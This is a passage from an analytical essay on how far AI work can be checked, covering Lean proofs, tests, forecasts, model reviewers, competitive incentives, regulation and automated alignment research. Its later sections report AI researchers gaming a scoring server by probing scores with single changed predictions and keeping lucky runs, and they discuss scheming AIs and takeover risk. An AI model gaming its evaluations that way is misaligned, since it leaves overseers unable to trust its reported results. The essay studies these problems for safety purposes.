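Most of the well-documented failures involved work that someone could have checked. A lawyer can look up a citation, a second programmer can read a change, and Greenblatt could have found the old code still running by searching for a minute. These cases support the third link in the argument, that users don't adequately check what they get. They are weak evidence that AI is moving into work that can't be checked, which is the kind of work the measurability gap is meant to describe. But they also weaken the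 reply, because keeping AI to checkable tasks doesn't protect users who don't check.

A memo on whether to enter a new market contains some work the manager can check now and some she can't. She can check its citations by opening the reports, and if she doesn't, more time or a stricter boss could fix that. But neither would let her verify today whether the firm should enter the market.

If the worker who spends 3 units doing the task by hand can't refuse it, the effect of a penalty depends on her reliability. At a reliability of 0.1, she starts to check once her loss from a failure rises from 6 to about 15. If her reliability is zero, no penalty makes her check. She passes on unchecked work until the loss reaches 22, and then goes back to doing the task by hand.

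An employer could also reward checking directly. Huang and colleagues show that this leads more workers to check, provided the employer can observe how much they check. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the reliability at which a worker starts to check, from 0.19 to about 0.15. But an employer who counts approvals as checks may get more of the silent approvals that He and colleagues found.

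Both the penalties and the original payoffs depend on failures being discovered. If only one in three is discovered and the worker gets full credit for the rest, the difference between success and failure is worth about 4.7 to her instead of 14, and she stops checking even with a reliability of 1. A manager may be in this position with the memo. She could catch some of its mistakes if she tried, but if the firm follows the memo's advice to stay out of the market, probably nobody will ask her about them.

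## How much work can be made checkable?

A manager who can't judge a memo today might be able to judge more of it next year if she has a better way to check it. Several methods can make work more checkable, and they differ in what they require and what they leave unchecked.

### Preparing the answer first

The simplest way to make work checkable is to prepare an answer key or a set of tests before the AI starts. This can take weeks, but a developer can then use the same key or tests on thousands of attempts. They may still be incomplete. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of asking for the name of any Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players is enough to check many answers immediately, but someone still has to look up the obscure players.

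Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with a check, such as a programming task with tests, from problems that people can check only because they already have the answer. Answer keys work well for training and exams. But unanswered questions have no answer key, and customers often pay for help with them.

Tests can cover new work, but someone has to decide what to test. In an essay on the limits of verification, Keles doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. If a programmer tests whether a sorting function puts its output in order but forgets to test whether the output contains the original items, a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

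A reliable check doesn't guarantee that AI can learn the task, either. Keles's example is finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but checking a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so a model has little to learn from its failures.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof can cover every possible case, while tests cover only a sample. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing it at Microsoft in 2013.

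An even number is twice a whole number, so a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by writing them as 2m and 2n. It then rewrites 2m + 2n as 2 × (m + n), which is also twice a whole number. Lean accepts this step because it follows from a rule of arithmetic. If the proof had 2 × (m × n) instead, Lean would reject it because no rule justifies that step.

Writing out every small step of a proof would take far too long, so Lean works in two layers, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A large program called the elaborator translates what a person or an AI wrote, including shortcuts, into basic steps, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks each one. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, not the AI that wrote the proof, and they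 don't need to know how the AI had the idea.

Kernels can have bugs too. In summer 2026, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026), one bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. To guard against such bugs, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

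### Seventeen million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

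Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces the communities' joint statement, which answers all four:

1. *Is the statement the right one?* Alpöge used the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had examined. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of it before anyone had a proof.
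2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. *Does it prove exactly that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found no difference.
4. *Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?* Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

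Xataka reports that one of the checkers took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Renting that much computing power would probably cost a few dollars, so almost anyone with the right skills could repeat the check, even though nobody could read the proof.

Older methods were much slower. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that nobody can pack spheres more tightly than a greengrocer stacks oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014. But much of that time went into writing a version that a computer could check, whereas Alpöge's proof was already in that form when he released it.

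### What a correct proof leaves open

In September 2026 OpenAI released another proof by AI, with a version in Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents it as a solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether they can "blow up", meaning the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point, and the proof established that they can.

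But Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most researchers wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up without an external force. The problem's official wording allows such a force, and OpenAI's model made up a very contrived one. Within two weeks, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can never answer the question for a fluid with no external force.

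Lean had worked correctly, and nobody had mistranslated the problem. The official wording, which is more than 20 years old, allowed an answer that most experts didn't want, as a rubric can. But Diego Córdoba, whose earlier work the proof built on, told Howlett that including a force makes sense because all known fluids are subject to one.

A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is worth having. OpenAI's written proof ran to 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that "the paper doesn't teach us much" in its current form, though he thought a thorough rewrite could make it useful (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the Riemann proof doesn't answer the question "why?", which he said is what mathematics is really about (quoted in The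 Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

These complaints are about understanding, and a proof can be valuable without it. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are now established. Alpöge also expects others to greatly simplify his argument. But a proof's value is still a matter of opinion, even when nobody doubts that it is correct.

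### Code that passes its tests

Software is harder to check than mathematics, because its users want more than any test covers. SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the best-known benchmarks for AI programming. It gave a model real problems from open-source projects and ran each project's tests on the solution. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

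These faults need different remedies. Developers can replace leaked problems with new ones, though they have to keep doing it. Discovering that a test rejects correct work requires someone to read and judge the solution, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

Work can also pass tests without being what a project wants, such as the untidy code that METR's reviewers rejected. The coding company Cognition tried to measure this directly in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

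A maintainer's approval is a better proxy for useful code than tests alone, but it is a judgement made at one moment, and some faults take years to appear.

### Splitting the work into parts

People who can't judge a whole task can often judge pieces of it. The manager could split her memo into four questions: how many potential customers there are, what competitors charge, whether the firm needs a licence, and what it would cost to pull out. She could give each question to a suitable expert. If each answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all four will be right about 81 per cent of the time.

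This takes more expert time, and it doesn't check whether the four answers support the recommendation or whether the list is missing a question more important than any on it.

Mathematics largely avoids both problems. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote a version of the proof in Lean, using about 29,500 smaller theorems, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Lean checks that each theorem follows from the ones it relies on, so the whole proof fails if a necessary piece is missing. No similar check catches the mistake when the manager forgets to ask about exchange rates, so it goes unnoticed until the firm loses money.

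### Waiting for the outcome

Some work becomes checkable if people wait. Instead of asking only for advice, a firm can ask an AI for the probability of specific events, such as whether a competitor will cut its prices by June. It can score each forecast once the result is in:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, while a more confident forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, then, exaggerating confidence leads to a worse score.

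But the firm needs many forecasts to tell skill from luck. Suppose it wants to know whether an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time or only 60 per cent. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing the worse AI and a 20 per cent chance of failing the better one, it needs about 140 results. A developer could collect that many quickly by asking about hundreds of firms, or by using past events whose outcomes the model hadn't learned in training.

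Forecasts that depend on a decision are harder to check. "If we enter, we will have 1,000 customers within a year" can be checked only if the firm enters.

Some scientific theories have taken much longer than a year to confirm. Dwarkesh Patel gives examples in an essay on scientific progress. The ancient Greeks dismissed Aristarchus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun because it implied that the nearer stars would seem to shift during the year. They do, but the shift is so small that nobody measured it until 1838. Copernicus revived the theory in 1543 with a model that, by Patel's account, was neither simpler nor more accurate than the old one. One reader remarked that any automatic checker trained on the data of the time would have penalized the correct theory.

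In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. But chlorine's is about 35.5, and more precise measurements made the fit worse. Scientists took almost a century to realize that they had been weighing mixtures of atoms with different weights.

A success can also mislead. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune almost exactly where the calculations had put it. They used the same reasoning about Mercury to propose a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity.

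Yet scientists accepted that the Earth moves well before 1838. Patel acknowledges this and credits a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to turn into a training reward. This is a fair objection to the view that people can't benefit from work until they can verify it. But a whole community exercised that judgement. In Patel's account, science needs stubborn people who back rival theories for decades, and most of them turn out to be wrong. A firm that has to decide within months can't rely on that process.

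### Models as reviewers

A second model can review a memo in seconds for a few cents, but Greenblatt's reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for.

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, three reviewers together miss less than 1 per cent. But if none of them can detect a particular 15 per cent of the faults, together they still miss about 15 per cent. This is why Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence". AI reviewers from different companies may share fewer blind spots, but they have learned from much of the same text.

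Model reviewers can still save time by choosing which work people check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 code changes have a serious fault, and the model flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the sound ones. People then read only 135 changes and can find 40 of the 50 faulty ones, but the other ten are among the 865 changes that nobody reads.

### Which cost falls faster?

For formal proof, AI seems to have sped up verification at least as much as production. The mathematician Floris van Doorn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that turning a one-page textbook proof into code took days or weeks, even when the computer already had all the definitions. Claude turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code in 11 days, though Anthropic had expected this to take several years. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that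 about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean.

Some of this extends to software. De Moura recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* gives the same ratio for a more recent job, translating 1,276 formal statements from a textbook. It estimates that people would need three months to translate them and two and a half years to verify the translations. AI did 97 per cent of the work on its own, and people spent about two days on six very hard statements before AI finished the rest.

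A program could write the specifications for that task automatically, because a translation is correct if it matches the original. Most new software has no original to match, so somebody has to work out what it should do.

The effort needed for checking has fallen much less for work that depends on human judgement. Epoch's staff still graded by hand in November, and the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was much more lenient than people. The best evidence that automated review can keep up comes from the software company that gave much of its reviewing to AI without an obvious fall in quality, but that company could at least see when a developer had to undo a change.

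A firm that orders strategy memos has no such signal, and even a good reviewer might not offset the increase in volume. If AI lets the firm order ten times as many memos with the same rate of serious faults, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those faults, twice as many will get through as before, when nobody reviewed the memos.

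## Could AI be kept to checkable work under competition?

People can decide not to give AI tasks that nobody can find a way to check. They ran companies, courts and laboratories on their own judgement long before AI, and they could keep doing so while AI writes tested code, proves theorems and collects market data. Much of AI's value may lie in such checkable work.

This reply can be right even if AI becomes very good at strategy. It only requires people to accept what they lose by going without AI's advice, and how much they lose depends on what their rivals do.

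### Where to draw the boundary

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued for picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services that could eventually automate almost everything people do, rather than as a single mind with its own goals. The forum LessWrong defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, takes a text, returns a translation, and then stops.

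Drexler's report mainly describes how AI might develop, so it doesn't ban anything. If his idea were made into a rule, it would permit any job with a fixed product, budget and deadline, and forbid open-ended jobs such as making money for an owner indefinitely. The memo would be allowed, since it is one document that takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Limits on time and resources restrict what an AI can do by itself, but they don't help anyone judge its advice.

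David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter boundary in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach requires a mathematical model of the part of the world the AI affects, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will have only those effects.

Suppose an AI orders stock for a warehouse that must never run short. In the model used to check it, customers buy at most 120 units a day and deliveries take at most three days. If the AI reorders the moment stock falls to 360 units, a verifier can prove that the warehouse won't run short, because customers can't buy more than 360 units before the delivery comes. The proof doesn't apply if a strike delays the delivery for a week.

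A strict version of this rule would permit the warehouse AI and forbid the memo, because nobody has a mathematical model of competitors and regulators that experts would accept. A firm could write one anyway, but judging whether the model was right would be about as hard as judging the memo. Andrew Dickson raised a similar objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs about a model give much weaker assurance about the physical world. ARIA, a British government research agency, has since set aside £59 million for a programme based on this approach, with intended uses such as balancing electricity grids. Engineers already have good models of grids, so success there would be little evidence that the approach works for business strategy.

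### Two firms and a share of the losses

Suppose two competing firms each make $10 million a year while keeping AI to work they can check. A firm that also hands AI its strategy and pricing saves $2 million in staff costs. If its rival doesn't do the same, the firm also takes $3 million of the rival's profit by deciding faster and charging less. Mistakes in the unchecked work cause average losses of $6 million a year, and the law determines how much of this the firm pays and how much falls on customers, suppliers and lenders.

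A firm that holds back makes $10 million if its rival also holds back, and $7 million if its rival delegates. The table shows what a firm makes by delegating, in millions of dollars.

| Share of losses the firm pays | Only this firm delegates | Both firms delegate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.5 | Both delegate and make more |
| 50% | 12 | 9 | Both delegate and make less |
| 90% | 9.6 | 6.6 | Both hold back |

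In the middle row, each firm does better by delegating whatever the other does, yet both would make more if neither did. This is the situation that people who doubt restraint have in mind. In the top row the firms have no regrets, because other people pay most of the bill. In the bottom row restraint needs no agreement at all. The general condition is:

a firm holds back if: share paid × losses > costs saved + profit at stake with the rival

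Here the firm holds back if it pays more than five-sixths of the losses, or about 83 per cent.

Full liability doesn't always solve the problem. If delegation saved $2 million but caused $4 million in losses, it would do more harm than good. A firm liable for all the losses would still delegate, because it would also take $3 million from its rival, which is a gain to the firm but not to society. If the losses were only $1 million, delegation would be worthwhile and a ban would be wasteful.

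The firms in the middle row could agree to hold back. A firm that broke the agreement would gain $2 million in the first year and lose $1 million in each later year, once its rival did the same, so a firm that expects to be around for a decade would lose money overall by cheating. But firms can't easily tell who wrote a rival's strategy, and the longer cheating goes unnoticed, the more the cheater gains. Competition law may also forbid the agreement.

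Liability also depends on detection. If victims can prove only half of their losses, a law that makes firms pay for all proven losses gives the result in the 50 per cent row. Courts may also excuse a firm that did what everyone else does, but they don't have to. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs had none. A court could likewise hold a firm liable for skipping checks that most firms skip, if the client could prove a loss.

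### Duties to check

Some rules already require people to check AI's work. In May 2023, while the AI-invented cases cited in *Mata v. Avianca* were in the news, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI in a filing or that a person had checked what it wrote against a traditional legal source. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers Texas considered but rejected a similar rule, noting that lawyers already had to make sure their filings were accurate.

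Competition does little to weaken a lawyer's duty to check AI's work, because the duty binds the lawyers on both sides and each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. But the duty mostly concerns citations, which some lawyers still fail to check, and it doesn't stop a lawyer from letting AI choose which argument to make.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, to design them so that people can oversee them. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

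These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards weren't ready and partly to reduce the burden on European business. The Act and its delay show that a large group of countries can agree to require oversight but will also postpone it when it looks expensive. Nobody yet knows how well the duties will work, and an overseer who can stop a system may not know when to. An ordinary strategy memo also isn't a high-risk use, so the firm in the example would have no such duty.

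### A model already on sale

A developer that wanted to restrict its customers to checkable work would first have to recognize which requests are hard to check. It can often recognize a request for help with a biological weapon from the subject alone, but whether work can be checked also depends on the customer. Two people may type the same request for a market-entry memo, and the one with twenty years' experience in that market will be better able to check the result than the one with none. A customer can also get the memo in parts, by asking separately for market figures, arguments for entry, arguments against it, and a summary of which arguments are stronger.

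Contracts can help a little. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review certain legal, medical and financial advice from Claude before it reaches consumers. But the rule covers only consumer services, and the company can't see whether the professional read the advice or just approved it. A developer that lets anyone download its model has even less control, since users can run it on their own machines and remove any restrictions.

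Developers have more power over what they train and when they release it. They can decline to train on business strategy, though skills from other training may carry over. They can also sell narrower products, such as a coding tool that delivers only code that passes its tests. With either choice, they will lose customers if a rival sells a model that will attempt any task.

### Six weeks

Anthropic is an example of a company slowing down despite competition. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.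 The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, eleven days after it completed the largest stock market flotation on record. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how restraint affects a company's value, and the price may have risen for other reasons.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and held it back for more safety tests. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* judged that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. Anthropic still became one of the leading companies, so a company can hold back for a while and survive. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that competition makes restraint impossible,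 though Anthropic's restraint did not stop other companies from going ahead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can do more than set an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also points out that Anthropic has to keep racing towards more powerful AI to lead by example this way.

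Other companies do sometimes hold back models. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

None of these companies restricted AI to checkable work. They changed when a model would be built or go on sale, and customers could then still use it for uncheckable work such as strategy memos. The measures are also modest, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments. One is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is far too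 short and wants the company to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of ability; the waits would then total 12 weeks.

### What governments could enforce

Amodei says that voluntary action isn't enough, because one careless company could endanger the public. The law he proposes would apply only to companies at the frontier. According to Diario TI, regulators could block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work.

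A government could probably enforce much of this, since there are only a few such companies and their data centres are enormous. It has no comparable way to watch the millions of offices where someone might ask for a memo, but it can make firms keep records, license some professions and let injured parties sue. Amodei supports liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, and doesn't think obeying an AI law should protect them from such lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone isn't enough.

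Governments can also make it legal for companies to hold back together. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down. In the two-firm example, this would put both companies in the middle row, where they want a bargain and are looking for someone to enforce it.

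Countries have the same problem, but no court has authority over them. A country bears much of the damage when its own AI gives bad advice, which works somewhat like liability. But more may be at stake in competition with a rival. If the $3 million in the example were $10 million, delegating would gain $12 million and cost $6 million, so both sides would delegate even if each paid for all its own mistakes, and each would end up with $6 million instead of $10 million. Countries may face similar incentives in military planning.

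Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger in practice and that the United States could manage the risk. Both favour limiting China's access to advanced chips. Rival governments might count each other's chips and inspect each other's data centres, but neither could verify that the other's generals had checked the advice they got from AI.

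### The case of safety research

A firm that goes without AI's advice may lose some profit. Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety researchers may have no acceptable way to go without it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, he uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, handling other risks and making strategic decisions. His argument needs four premises:

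1. AI will become so capable that people can't stay safe by supervising it if it turns against them.
2. Making such AI trustworthy will take a great deal of new research that people can't judge well.
3. People can't do this research themselves in the time available.
4. Nobody will buy enough extra time.

The second premise is the most disputed. Greenblatt thinks that even a 70 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by vastly superhuman AI would require large advances beyond today's methods. The third premise depends on how fast AIs work compared with people. Greenblatt suggests that AIs about as able as top human experts might work more than 30 times faster, so people could need more than two years to match a month of the AIs' progress.

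The fourth premise of Greenblatt's argument is a version of the claim that competition defeats restraint, so the argument isn't evidence for that claim, though it does show how much depends on it. Greenblatt also says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that more time would be "highly preferable".

He would hand the research over only to AIs that are just capable enough to do it, because he expects more capable systems to be harder to align and more likely to be secretly working against people. The first such AIs wouldn't have to be perfect if they were good enough to make their successors better, and those could improve the next ones. If that starts well, he gives the AIs perhaps a 90 per cent chance or better of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as a month. Starting well is the hard part, because it means trusting AI with the same kind of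 work that he found it oversold. In Redwood Research's April post, he calls the outcome he fears "Slopolis", in which highly capable AIs produce poor work that looks good wherever people can't easily check it.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next is safe could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*). People can't safely test a powerful AI by letting it loose to see whether it does serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Someone must also combine hundreds of results that may share the same mistaken assumption, so the overall conclusion about safety can be wrong even when each result is correct.

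They also expect AIs to make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an AI might write a test for scheming and save it as "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested can see. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier errors. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, and they later corrected the mistake. If reviewers misjudge a powerful AI, there might be no time to correct the error.

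### An alignment problem with a score

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful about keeping safety research checkable. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Because this AI would work at about their level, they could still read and understand what it did. He adds that researchers already have ways to score progress in several areas, and could write and refine rubrics for others. Judging which ideas are worth pursuing takes up only a small part of his team's time.

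One reader replied that such judgement can't be separated out. An AI that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention, so all of the work involves decisions that are hard to check. If many copies of one model do the research, they may also make the same mistakes, and science relies on people making different ones. This seems a strong objection to any plan that gives AI the checkable parts of research and leaves the rest to people.

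In April 2026 Leike announced a public attempt to automate alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe how they gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. They score each method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

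score = (result with the weak teacher − the teacher's own result) / (result with correct answers − the teacher's own result)

If the teacher gets 60 per cent right and the strong model gets 80 per cent after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A new method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent closes 15 of those points, so its score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23, while nine AIs reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The AIs chose their own experiments and shared results on a forum. They didn't have the correct answers and sent their predictions to a separate server that returned only a score.

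The AIs still found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one ignored the teacher because the most common answer was usually right. On programming problems, AIs ran the code to see whether it worked. Some changed a single prediction and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had kept mathematics and programming for later tests and used conversation data, which was harder to game, for the main result. But the AIs could submit as often as they liked, so they could also keep whichever training run scored well by luck.

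The best method did well on new subjects, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. This was a weak test, because they tried only one idea in a simple form.

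Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which made it unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. According to Leike (2026), the team also chose it because better ways to learn from a weak teacher might let AI researchers move on to vaguer problems, where people can give only weak supervision.

In a broader follow-up from August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. They picked faults that public benchmarks already measure, and argued that this made the work comparatively safe to automate because benchmark scores, rather than a fallible person's judgment, determine whether a fix works. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the AIs had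 never seen, and did so on larger models.

On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. When the AIs worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Somebody therefore has to choose a good set of benchmarks, and it is hard to check whether a set captures deception.

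These experiments are some of the best support for the reply because they show that AI can do a useful part of safety research when its work is scored. They are weaker evidence that this part will be enough. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations, which would leave people with the work that is hardest to check.

### Buying time

If people can't judge the remaining work fast enough, they could slow AI development until they can. Greenblatt mentions a pause of several decades in which people do the alignment research, but thinks it would be harder to bring about than handing the work to AI. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. Anthropic's own delay is about a tenth of a year.

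Extra time would help most if researchers knew how to use it. They could run more experiments that can already be scored, and people could read more of what AI produces. It is less clear how much extra time would help with vaguer tasks. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 looking for better ways to supervise them, and he reported in January that the team hadn't made much progress and didn't really know why.
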